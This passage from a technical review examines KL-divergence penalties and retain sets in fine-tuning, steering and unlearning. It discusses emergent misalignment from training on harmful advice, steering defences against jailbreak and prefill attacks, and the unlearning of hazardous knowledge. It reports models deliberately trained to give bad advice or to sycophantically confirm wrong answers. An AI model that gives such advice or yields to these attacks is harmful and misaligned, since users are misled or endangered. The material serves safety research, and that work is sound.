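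The general solution also changed the model's predictions more, with about twice the narrow solution's KL divergence from the chat model on both medical and general questions. The penalty is meant to produce a gap on general questions, but the retain set contained no medical questions, so the penalty did not act on those directly. Soligo and Turner suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction that the model's output is unusually sensitive to. The later paper adds that the general solution has more influence on predictions for pretraining text, and the talk by Soligo and colleagues specifies that this is true when the two solutions have equal parameter length.

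When the researchers removed the KL term and continued training, both the steering vector and the adapters went back to the general solution. The penalty therefore has to stay throughout training on the harmful data. Adding the term when training a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow.

### Why the narrow solution has a higher loss

A broadly misaligned model fits bad medical advice better than a model trained to give only that. Turner suggested in a comment that this is because the narrow solution has to work like a gate, which first checks whether a question is medical, and the gate sometimes fails. Cross-entropy penalizes such failures heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of medical questions but only 0.001 on the 5% that it fails to recognize. Its average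 loss is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91, or about 0.83, which is higher than the general model's even though the narrow model does better on 95% of the questions.

One reader of the post objected that a language model can easily tell when a question is medical, and that it could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming misaligned on unrelated questions. Another reader replied that the gate need not fail outright. The model may be only 95% sure that a question about jaw pain falls within the field for bad advice, and it then has to hedge its answer, which the general solution never has to do. Turner offered his account as a possibility and had not yet tested it, for instance by checking whether the narrow model's loss is concentrated on a few borderline questions.

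The difference in medical loss also has a simpler explanation, which is that the general solution minimizes only that loss, while the narrow one minimizes it plus a penalty. If both optimizations succeed, the narrow solution cannot have the lower medical loss. The difference is therefore weak evidence about what is natural for language models to learn. The return to the general solution after the penalty was removed is stronger evidence. Some movement was expected, but the optimizer could have settled at a nearby narrow solution and did not.

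Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for such alternatives by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with the finding that narrow solutions have somewhat higher loss. However, a search over schedules cannot rule out a narrow solution that gradient descent seldom reaches.

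The data may also have made the general solution easier. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers under a system prompt that asked for subtle misalignment. One reader argued that a short, unconditional instruction like this is easier to absorb than the same instruction with a condition attached. Response length can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in length accounted for most of an effect in which a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. If retain texts differ from target texts in length or format, a model could learn to behave badly only in the format of the target texts. The parallel examples in Soligo and Turner's retain set reduce this risk.

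In their talk, Soligo and colleagues note that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether these measures predict how a model will generalize. The experiments give stronger evidence that training with a KL penalty can find a narrow vector than they do about why training without the penalty finds the broad one.

### A repeat on another model

*em-risky_financial-narrow*, a model card by the account cds-jb on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a similar experiment on Qwen3-14B, with rank-32 adapters in every layer and no steering vectors. Companion model cards cover medicine (*em-bad_medical-narrow*), driving (*em-reckless_driving-narrow*) and home repair (*em-unsafe_diy-narrow*). Another pair, *em bad heat narrow* and *em bad heat broad*, uses a dataset called "bad_heat". None of this is peer-reviewed, but each penalized model has a counterpart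 trained on the same data without the penalty. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Retain set | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Questions in the field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Extended | 33.5% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| "bad_heat" | Extended | 53.8% | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| Medicine | Original | 23.8% | 3.8% | 32.2% |
| Driving | Original | 19.5% | 5.0% | 44.0% |
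| Home repair | Original | 19.8% | 0.3% | 28.7% |

The penalty greatly reduced general misalignment in all five cases, but did not always eliminate it when used with the original retain set from Soligo and Turner's project. The model trained on reckless driving, for example, suggested scamming someone on campus out of twenty dollars when asked how to make money quickly. According to cds-jb, the original set did not cover the kind of question where the misalignment appeared, so cds-jb added 1,500 aligned answers to open-ended questions about values and identity. The two models trained with the extended set gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples each.

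Those zeros come from only eight general questions, with 50 samples each. cds-jb checked that none of the added questions duplicated a test question, but they are still of the same general type as the test questions. The result therefore shows that the penalty works on the kinds of questions the retain set covers, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds.

The penalty can also weaken the intended change. On "bad_heat", the model trained without the penalty gave misaligned answers to 72.5% of questions in the field, and the penalized model to 40.8%. Turner likewise reports that models steered with the general vectors gave more bad advice on held-out medical questions than models steered with the narrow ones.

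The penalty weights in the two projects may be closer than they look. cds-jb used 0.658 per nat of divergence at each token. This is 100,000 divided by 151,936, the size of Qwen3-14B's vocabulary, so it looks like a conversion from code that averages the divergence over the vocabulary instead of summing it. If Soligo and Turner's code averages the same way, their weight of one million corresponds to about 6.6 per nat. That would be ten times the weight cds-jb used, and could be another reason why some misalignment remained in the repeat.

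### Training the model to ignore the vector

An earlier method reverses the arrangement. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, leave the steering vectors fixed and train the model's weights so that the vectors have little effect on ordinary requests. They call the method KL-then-steer (KTS). It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta,v}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

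where p_{θ,v} is the distribution of the model with trained weights θ and steering vector v, and p₀ is that of the original model without steering. This is reverse KL, and it is the whole objective, with no target loss. Because the vector is active from the beginning, the KL term has an effect from the first step.

The training loop runs as follows:

1. Pick a concept such as crime or anger, and sample 5 to 10 sentences about it, each paired with a sentence about a harmless subject such as tennis.
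2. Take the difference between the average activations of the two groups as the steering vector, and multiply it by a random strength between −c and c.
3. Run the steered model on a batch of ordinary requests from UltraChat, a large collection of chat dialogues.
4. Update a rank-128 adapter to reduce the divergence from the original model's predictions.

One batch in eight omits the steering vector, so that the model also stays close to the original without one. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU and used 200,000 UltraChat examples. In early trials, the KL loss worked better than supervised training on the original model's outputs.

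Stickland and colleagues then steered the trained model with a difference-of-averages vector for refusing harmful requests. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on two kinds of attack. One used a set of harmful requests, many wrapped in known jailbreak prompts. The other, prefilling, starts the model's reply with the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary multi-turn questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of ten.

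| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO adapter | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KTS with DPO adapter | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

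KTS reduced the side effects. Bringing the original model's jailbreak success rate down to about 17.6% took a steering strength of 0.75, which left it with an MT-Bench score of 4.67. The KTS model had a success rate within 0.1 percentage points of that at a strength of 0.5, and it scored 6.43. At a strength of 0.75, its score fell to 5.17, so KTS only partly prevented the side effects.

The paper's main claim is that its best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks and lowers MT-Bench by only 1.5%, but no model in the results has both figures. The 1.5% matches KTS at a strength of 0.5, which reduced jailbreak success from 20.3% to 17.7%, a relative drop of 13%. Merging KTS with an adapter trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones, gave a relative drop of 33% and lowered MT-Bench by 3.5%. The DPO adapter alone had the same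 MT-Bench score as KTS and allowed fewer jailbreaks. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

The protection also worked with a different kind of vector, one against sycophancy (here, agreeing with an answer the user suggests), although the KTS model's training had used neither this vector nor this task. With the vector applied at the same strength, the original model chose the suggested answer 41% of the time and the KTS model 35%. The KTS model also answered more questions correctly, 41% against 37%.

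### Why steering still works on jailbreak prompts

If the training had succeeded on every possible prompt, the vectors would have had no effect. Stickland and colleagues explain that the training prompts are ordinary questions, which jailbreak prompts do not resemble. The model learned to cancel the vector's effect on the prompts it saw in training, but not on jailbreaks.

KTS therefore relies on the KL penalty having little effect on prompts unlike those it was trained on, which was a weakness in the narrow-misalignment experiments. The KTS objective has no term that singles out jailbreaks, so the penalty presumably has little effect on any other prompts unlike UltraChat either. A harmless request in an unusual format, or one for a story about a crime, might still be refused. MT-Bench would probably miss these refusals because its questions are mostly ordinary requests like those in the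 training data.

An alternative is to steer only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as unsafe. Stickland and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 2, which flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, so the original model's score stayed at 6.53 with a steering strength of 0.5. But the classifier also missed some attacks, and jailbreak success fell only from 20.3% to 20.0%, compared with 19.3% when every prompt was steered.

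## Choosing the retain set

Experiments with KL-then-steer and narrow misalignment suggest that a KL penalty mainly preserves behavior on prompts like those in the retain set. The retain prompts therefore determine which damage the penalty can measure. They also determine which wanted changes it penalizes, because editing or unlearning often has to change answers to some prompts besides the targets.

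### Four kinds of retain prompt

The examples below assume the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris.

| Retain set | Example | Damage it can reveal | Wanted change it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | A Wikipedia passage about glaciers | Loss of fluency or broad knowledge | Very little, unless the text mentions the target |
| Related entities | "Pike Place Market is in the city of" | Confusion between the target and things linked to it | Consequences of the edit, such as a new answer to "The tallest tower near Pike Place Market is" |
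| Similar wording | "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of" | A change tied to the phrasing | A change meant for every question of that form |
| Target prompts | "The Space Needle is in the city of" | Disturbance among the other possible next words | The target change itself |

General text is the easiest to obtain, but little of it is closely related to the target. The random questions in zsRE had the same problem, so they detected almost none of the damage caused by fact-editing methods.

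Damage is more likely in answers about related entities, but it is harder to say which of those answers should stay the same. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) separates direct neighbors, which have an explicit link to the forget target, from indirect ones, which only share a context with it. For the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi, the indirect neighbors include other Italian historians of a similar period. Direct neighbors cause more disputes about what the model should forget. If the target is J. K. Rowling, a penalty for changing the answer to "What was Emma Watson's first lead role?" preserves the answer "Harry Potter". That is right if the request covers Rowling's private life, but questionable if it covers her books.

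A KL penalty on the target prompts directly opposes the target loss. Suppose an edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 and leaves the proportions among all other tokens unchanged. This is the cleanest possible way to make the change, but its reverse KL is still 0.9 ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.999), or about 5.9 nats. One remedy is to leave out the target token and compare the distributions over the remaining tokens, as FishBack does when it measures side effects. ROME avoids the conflict by applying the penalty to a single prompt about the edited subject's category instead of the edited fact.

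Penalizing divergence on the target prompts may still be worthwhile, since lower divergence on a new task correlated with less forgetting on other tasks in experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. But such a penalty measures divergence only on the target prompts, so it cannot detect damage on others.

### Questions with the same wording

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested which neighbors suffer most. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten famous people, using 150 questions that the model could answer beforehand. They then measured the damage on three sets of questions that the model should still have answered:

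- 182 questions about linked people, whose Wikipedia pages link to a target's page and back.
- 150 questions about people in the same profession as a target.
- 212 questions worded like the forget questions but about entities outside the other sets, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" to match "When was J. K. Rowling born?"

Before the wording of the questions was compared, GPT-4o replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder. The difference between two questions is the fewest character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer question. Their similarity is one minus this difference. Questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 counted as similar, and the other two sets contained only questions with a similarity of 0.4 or less.

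They used four forgetting methods: gradient ascent, NPO, fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, and DPO with those answers as the preferred ones. They tuned each method to produce a similar amount of forgetting, with no retain loss at this stage. Their utility score averages four measures of answer quality, and the table shows how much the score fell on each set.

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
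|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Under every method, scores fell most on the similarly worded questions, by about 3 to 12 percentage points more than on the other two sets. This difference is modest, given that all three sets lost at least 42%. Some of it arises because the similarly worded questions started with a higher score (0.77, against 0.71 and 0.73) and had more to lose.

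The same caution applies to a follow-up in which Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions. The similarly worded set again lost more, for example 56% against 49% under gradient ascent, but the final scores were almost equal, at 0.310 and 0.313. The gap persisted after paraphrasing, which suggests that something besides surface wording contributes to it, such as the kind of fact the question asks for.

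Their results on TOFU are harder to interpret. According to the text, scores fell more on similarly worded questions there too, but the appendix table shows the opposite for three of the four methods. Under gradient ascent, for example, the printed scores work out to a loss of 35% on similarly worded questions and 42% on the other neighbors. Swapped column headings would explain the discrepancy. The TOFU sets also had only 34 questions each, so most of the evidence comes from the experiment with real people.

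Another test used the same question forms for different kinds of entity. Gradient ascent lowered scores by 51% on questions about other people, and by between 79% and 84% on questions about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. If closeness to the forgotten people drove the damage, the questions about other people should have had the largest drop. Chang and Lee conclude that wording matters more than the type of entity. The model's knowledge of the non-human entities may also have been weaker, since it scored lower on those questions before unlearning. Some entries in this table look like copying errors, because the gradient ascent and NPO scores are identical for all four non-human types.

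The forget questions share a form, and unlearning may disrupt how the model answers questions in that form because this is an easy way to reduce its accuracy on them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds a matching pattern in relearning, where similar wording matters more than shared topic in bringing forgotten answers back.

### Which neighbors protect the others

Chang and Lee next used each of the three sets in turn as the retain set and measured utility on all three. They again tuned the runs for similar forgetting. The table gives the average over the four methods with a KL penalty, calculated from their detailed results.

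| Retain set | Utility on linked people | Utility on same profession | Utility on similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| No retain loss | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Linked people | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Same profession | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Similar wording | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Using the similarly worded questions as the retain set gave the best average protection to every set, including the two they did not belong to. On their own set, they preserved 7.35 percentage points more of the original utility than the other retain sets did. Even with this retain set, more than half the utility was lost. Most of the gain came from the gradient ascent and NPO runs. With "I don't know" fine-tuning, the model scored 0.16 on similarly worded questions with the penalty and 0.17 without it.

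The other two retain sets did no better on average than no penalty, even on the questions they contained. In one case, adding a KL penalty on same-profession questions to gradient ascent lowered utility on those questions from 0.42 to 0.29. At equal forgetting, a working penalty should not lower utility on the questions it covers. The drop more likely came from variation between runs and from the retuning, since a run that needs more training to reach the same forgetting can do more damage. Differences of a few hundredths between retain sets are therefore hard to trust without repeated runs.

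With cross-entropy as the retain loss, similarly worded questions had a larger advantage on their own set, 14.7 points. On linked people they came second, scoring 0.33 against 0.35 for the linked-people set. The paper does not describe a split between training and test neighbor questions, so part of the larger advantage could come from memorization. Memorization does not explain the gains on the other two sets.

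### Linked people and recovered neighbors

Earlier work favored related entities. In *Opt-Out*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for forgetting 20 people with popular Wikipedia pages. From the people whose pages linked to and from each target's page, they chose the ten with the most page views over three years as neighbors. Some targets shared neighbors, so there were 144 distinct neighbors in total. GPT-4o turned the Wikipedia pages into question-answer pairs, 15,651 for the forget set and 90,954 for the retain set.

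The method combines NPO on the forget set, cross-entropy on the retain set and a penalty on weight changes, but has no KL penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO alone reduced a combined score for retained knowledge from 51.2 to 0.0, while NPO with a retain loss kept it at 46.6. The average over eight general benchmarks was 37.5 without the retain loss and 62.8 with it, against 64.7 for the original model. However, the retain data also included 50,000 general instructions, so this comparison does not show how much the linked people contributed.

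*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares neighbor data with general text more directly. Its system, MAGE, requires only the name of the person to forget. It queries the model about that person ten times and keeps the entities that appear in enough of the answers. Repeating this for those entities produces a graph of what the model associates with the target. The neighbor questions come from random walks through the graph that avoid the target. When the target is Taylor Swift, the answer to one such question is Ed Sheeran.

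One experiment used gradient ascent and a retain loss to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget people from the RWKU benchmark, then replaced the neighbor questions in the retain set with Wikipedia data. The forget and neighbor scores both measure overlap with the correct answers, so a lower forget score and a higher neighbor score are better.

| Retain loss | Retain data | Forget score | Neighbor score |
|---|---|---|---|
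| Before unlearning | none | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| KL | Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.603 |
| KL | Neighbors | 0.541 | 0.616 |
| Cross-entropy | Wikipedia | 0.483 | 0.564 |
| Cross-entropy | Neighbors | 0.486 | 0.584 |

With a KL penalty, unlearning with Wikipedia as the retain set lowered the neighbor score by 0.087. Switching to neighbor data recovered 0.013 of that, or about 15%. The switch also recovered about 15% under cross-entropy. Forgetting became slightly weaker in both cases, which may account for some of the gain.

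Training settings made at least as much difference as the retain data. Gradient ascent with no retain loss, run at a higher learning rate and for one more epoch, had a forget score of 0.537 and a neighbor score of 0.638, both better than those of the KL run with neighbor data. This is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that changing the retain data had a small effect in this experiment.

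The three works make different comparisons, so their results do not conflict. Li and colleagues found that neighbors worked slightly better than general text, while Chang and Lee found that neighbors with similar wording worked somewhat better than other kinds. Choi and colleagues did not test wording separately, but their questions about linked people probably shared some wording with the forget questions. GPT-4o wrote both sets from the same kind of page, and both should contain many questions about birthplaces, careers and awards. Chang and Lee deliberately removed such overlaps. Together, the three results would support a retain set of questions about related people, with some worded like the forget questions.

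### Damage near the forgotten topic

A retain set of general text can preserve general abilities while the model fails on harmless questions that happen to mention the forgotten topic. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call the ability at risk forget-adjacent utility. They tested unlearning on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge, with general text from WikiText as the retain data. They measured the damage in three ways, always scoring only the answer to a harmless multiple-choice question from MMLU:

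- They inserted material related to the forgotten topic into the question.
- They placed a hazardous WMDP question before the harmless one.
- They put either a harmless cue or one close to hazardous biology before the same question. They then recorded accuracy with the second cue and how much further it moved the answer scores from the original model's.

Their comparison includes RMU, which pushes the activations on forget texts toward a random target, and RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training. These are the accuracies for Zephyr-7B-β, averaged over ten runs:

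| Model | Plain MMLU | Related material inserted | After a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

All three unlearned models score nearly as well on plain MMLU as they did before unlearning. When a hazardous question precedes the MMLU question, RMU and RMU-LAT score close to the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the RMU model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when a preface to the question mentioned biosecurity.

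RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction) tries to avoid this by controlling where the activations on forget texts go:

1. It runs the model on retain text and selects 5,000 activations at layer 7, spread as widely as possible, as anchors.
2. For each token of a forget text, it finds the three nearest anchors and trains the model to move that token's activation toward them.
3. At layer 8, it penalizes the squared distance between the modified and original activations on retain text.
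4. It keeps updating the anchors from new retain text as training proceeds.

The idea is that later layers can process an activation that resembles one from ordinary text, whereas a random target may be unlike any they received during training. The retain term is a distance between hidden activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about a KL penalty.

With the same retain text throughout, two changes to the method reduced accuracy after a hazardous question much more than they reduced plain MMLU. Reversing the direction of step 2, so that activations move away from the anchors, left plain MMLU at 57.1 but reduced accuracy after a hazardous question from 43.0 to 24.0. Lowering the weight of the retain term from 260 to 80 reduced plain MMLU by 1.3 points and accuracy after a hazardous question by 13.7.

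### How many retain examples

In one test by Ling and colleagues, the number of retain examples had little effect on general ability. Cutting the WikiText retain data from 500 examples to 25 lowered MMLU from 56.6 to 56.0, and the scores for sizes in between showed no steady trend. This may be because each example contains many tokens and the retain term applies to each of them. General text also draws on the same broad abilities repeatedly, so a few passages may protect most of what MMLU measures.

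This result does not show that 25 examples are enough for every purpose. If 1% of prompts are of a kind that the intervention would damage, a random sample of 25 has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of including none of them, compared with 0.7% for a sample of 500. Covering rare kinds of prompt therefore requires either a large random sample or deliberate selection, and selection takes much less work when someone already knows where damage is likely.

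### How an average hides damage

Even when the retain set includes the right prompts, a penalty that is a plain average can be small despite a large change on one of them. If an intervention changes the predictions on only one of 100 prompts, with a divergence of 2 nats, the mean is 0.02 nats. On that prompt, a forward KL of 2 nats could mean that an answer the model was certain of now has a probability of about 14%.

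Harmless drift can also produce a similar mean. If the most likely token's probability rises from 0.7 to about 0.79 on each of the 100 prompts, the mean forward KL is 0.024 nats, slightly higher than in the first case, but the model still ranks the same token first on every prompt.

Averaging KL divergence over tokens can hide a single wrong word in a long answer. If the divergence is 2 nats at that word and zero at the other 49 tokens, the answer averages 0.04 nats per token. If the retain set has 99 other answers of the same length, all unchanged, the average over the set is 0.0004 nats per token.

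The same dilution affects the gradient. In the set of 100 prompts, the damaged prompt's gradient counts for a hundredth of its full size, so a small improvement in the target loss can outweigh it. Raising the penalty weight protects that prompt more strongly, but it does the same for the 99 others, including any where some change is acceptable.

Reporting the largest divergences, or a high percentile, would expose the damaged prompt. A separate average for each kind of prompt would too, if the groups are small or uniform enough. During training, one can give each group equal weight or penalize the squared divergence of each prompt. With squares, one prompt at 2 nats adds 0.04 to the mean, while 100 prompts at 0.02 nats together add 0.0004. But a single prompt that ought to change can then dominate the penalty, so mistakes in choosing the retain set do more harm.

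### Can any retain set cover what a model knows?

In "Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives", Ji and colleagues object that a retain set is only a small sample of the practically unlimited knowledge a model should keep. They propose training a small assistant model to remember only the forget texts, then subtracting its logits from the original model's. The assistant's main task is better defined because the forget texts are limited. But its logits must still be nearly flat on all other texts, or the subtraction will distort predictions there. Checking this also requires a sample of texts on which predictions should not change.

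Experiments show that a penalty also protects prompts outside the retain set, so the objection is not decisive. Without its retain term, RA² reduced the MMLU score to 26.8. With the term, computed only on WikiText, the score stayed at 56.6, although those passages can have contained only a small part of the knowledge the test requires. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so preserving the computation for some prompts helps others that depend on it.

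It is harder to predict how far protection spreads. With the same WikiText passages, RA² was 13.7 points below the original model after a hazardous question. A low penalty therefore cannot guarantee safety on everything outside the sample, as the objection holds, but that is not a reason to drop the penalty.

It is more practical to concentrate the sample where damage is most likely. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* uses two phases, first raising the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on less related retained examples, then limiting the damage to closely related ones. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a KL penalty with mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data. It reports the best overall results when the mixed-in examples are those on which an aligned and a misaligned model differ most in perplexity, a measure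 of how poorly a model predicts a text. These examples help because the unwanted change visibly affects them.

This kind of selection requires some idea of the damage in advance. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* notes that forget and retain sets are rarely available at the start, because unlearning usually begins with an unwanted output, and the main difficulty is finding the relevant data. One can run the intervention once without a penalty, find the prompts whose outputs changed most, and add to the retain set those whose outputs should have stayed the same. This detects damage only on the prompts searched, so they should cover a much broader range than the final retain set.

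### Separate prompts for evaluation

The optimizer directly lowers the divergence on the retain prompts, so a low value there partly results from training on them. The problem is easy to see with cross-entropy. In runs by Singh and colleagues, SimNPO improved on its retain training questions and got worse on held-out ones. A KL penalty does not reward memorizing the correct answers, but a model can still match the original model on the retain prompts and drift on others.

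A random split of the retain questions is the minimum. Choi and colleagues divided theirs into training, validation and test parts in a ratio of 8:1:1. The validation part is needed for comparing retain sets or penalty weights, because comparing them on the test questions fits those choices to the test questions. But if the split assigns individual questions, questions about the same people appear in all three parts, and the test gives little evidence about neighbors the penalty never covered.

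A stricter evaluation keeps whole subjects, question forms and contexts out of training. For example, if a run unlearns famous people, the evaluation could hold out all questions about some people linked to them, hold out a question form such as "Which award did X win?", and put a question about a forgotten person before some of the harmless questions. The retain set should still include other linked people and other question forms, so that the evaluation measures whether protection extends to new cases.

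## Setting the penalty weight

For small interventions, a tenfold increase in the penalty weight λ lowers the KL divergence on the retain prompts about a hundredfold but reduces progress on the target only tenfold. Larger interventions do not follow this rule, and the same λ can be a strong penalty in one paper and negligible in another. Practitioners therefore have to find λ by experiment or replace it with an explicit limit on the divergence.

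### The simplest case

Suppose the intervention has a single parameter u, which starts at zero. Each unit of movement lowers the target loss by g, and the divergence on the retain prompts is ½Fu², where F is the Fisher matrix reduced to one number. The optimizer then minimizes

$$-gu + \frac{\lambda}{2}Fu^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the drift and the resulting divergence:

$$u = \frac{g}{\lambda F}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{g^2}{2\lambda^2 F}$$

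The drift is inversely proportional to λ, and the divergence is inversely proportional to λ². The target gain (the fall in the target loss) is gu, so as λ increases, it shrinks at the same rate as the drift and more slowly than the divergence.

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 on a retain prompt, and u is the change in that token's logit, then F is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With g = 1, a weight of 10 gives u = 0.48 and a divergence of about 0.024 nats. Raising the weight to 100 reduces the divergence to about 0.00024 nats, but it also reduces the target gain from 0.48 to 0.048.

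The weight also sets how much the target loss must fall to justify a given increase in divergence. With λ = 10, a change that adds 0.01 nats of divergence lowers the total loss only if it reduces the target loss by more than 0.1.

With many parameters, g becomes a vector and the solution is F⁻¹g/λ. In this approximation, λ changes the length of the intervention but not its direction, so raising λ has the same effect as scaling down a finished steering vector.

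### When the formula fails

The quadratic form underestimates the drift when λ is small. The table repeats the example with the exact forward KL.

| λ | KL from the formula | Exact KL at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.265 | no limit |

The gradient of forward KL with respect to this logit is the token's new probability minus its original probability of 0.7, so it can never exceed 0.3. If λ is below about 3.3, a target gradient of 1 therefore outweighs the penalty however far the logit has moved. Near that value, a small reduction in λ can turn moderate drift into drift that ruins the model.

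The target gain per unit of movement also changes over long distances. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed steering with a difference of averages in a simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. As the strength grows, most tokens, including most that express the wanted concept, become more likely, peak and then become less likely. The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt. They confirmed the predictions on eleven language models. Past the peak, further movement adds divergence and makes the wanted token less likely.

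Many target losses also level off once the model shows the wanted behavior. Suppose the loss starts with the same slope of 1 but reaches its minimum at u = 0.5, as (u − 0.5)² does. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 then raises the drift only from 0.45 to 0.49, and the divergence by about a fifth instead of a hundredfold. Below some weight, the target loss alone determines where the optimizer stops.

Early stopping also weakens the effect of λ, because the penalty has no gradient at the start. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the drift after 20 steps is 0.20 without a penalty, 0.165 with λ = 10 and 0.047 with λ = 100. Raising λ from 10 to 100 then lowers the KL divergence by a factor of about 12 rather than 100. If λ is above about 950, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training diverges unless the learning rate is lower.

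### Why weights differ between papers

Consider a 100-token retain text with an average divergence of 0.02 nats per token. The penalty depends on how the code combines the tokens.

| Convention | Penalty before weighting | Weight with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 2 nats | 1 |
| Average over tokens | 0.02 nats | 100 |
| Average over tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000 | 0.00000013 | 15 million |

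The last convention may explain why the narrow-misalignment experiments use a weight of one million. ROME's printed factor of 100 applies to a single next-token distribution, so it doesn't convert to a fixed weight for a whole text.

Summing over tokens also gives a 100-token text ten times the influence of a 10-token text with the same divergence per token, while averaging within each text gives them equal influence. If the code also sums over the batch, going from 8 retain texts per batch to 32 quadruples the penalty. Doubling the target loss has the same effect as halving λ. Changing the learning rate or number of steps changes how much of the penalty's effect appears before training ends.

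The same term can refer to different quantities even within one paper. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, the locality loss compares a model's outputs before and after an edit. For a fact-checking model, those outputs are the probabilities of true and false. For a question-answering model, they are the next-token distributions at each token of the correct answer. A weight that works for one task is therefore weak evidence of what will work for the other.

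### Measured trade-offs

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared a KL penalty with six other ways of limiting unwanted generalization. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers as retain data. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and anything below 80 counted as misaligned. A method succeeded if the trained model gave bad advice on medical questions and aligned answers on everything else.

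Mixing the retain data into the training set slightly worsened alignment on general questions. Giving those examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behavior. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of alignment and medical behavior. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further, but no method removed it. Soligo and Turner also found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing in good advice.

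One reader of the post was surprised by the gap between the KL penalty and mixing, because the two should have much the same effect if the original model wrote the retain answers. But with only about 300 examples, training on cross-entropy can still make the model memorize them.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of them, the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model learned to confirm incorrect answers too. The retain data contained corrections of false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty did well, but the best result came from gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with the retain data. The differences are uncertain because results varied widely across the six training seeds.

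How much λ appears to matter also depends on the test. For the unlearning method RA², the retain weight had little effect on plain MMLU accuracy but a large effect on accuracy after a hazardous question. A sweep over λ that measures only general ability could therefore make almost any value look acceptable.

### A limit instead of a fixed weight

A fixed weight determines the damage only indirectly. One can instead set a limit ε on the divergence, and minimize the target loss subject to KL ≤ ε. The usual way to solve this is to add λ(KL − ε) to the target loss and update λ during training:

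$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\mathrm{KL} - \varepsilon)\big)$$

Here λ is called a multiplier, and η_λ sets how fast it changes. λ rises while the divergence is above the limit, which strengthens the penalty, and falls while the divergence is below it, which leaves the optimizer more room to reduce the target loss. In the one-parameter example, λ settles at g/√(2Fε), which is 10 for a limit of 0.024 nats. Doubling the target loss would quadruple the divergence at a fixed weight of 10, but the multiplier rises to 20 and keeps the divergence at 0.024 nats.

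A limit ε in nats per token is therefore easier to carry over to another experiment than a weight λ. The limit can't be zero, though, because the gradient of KL vanishes at zero divergence and the required λ grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

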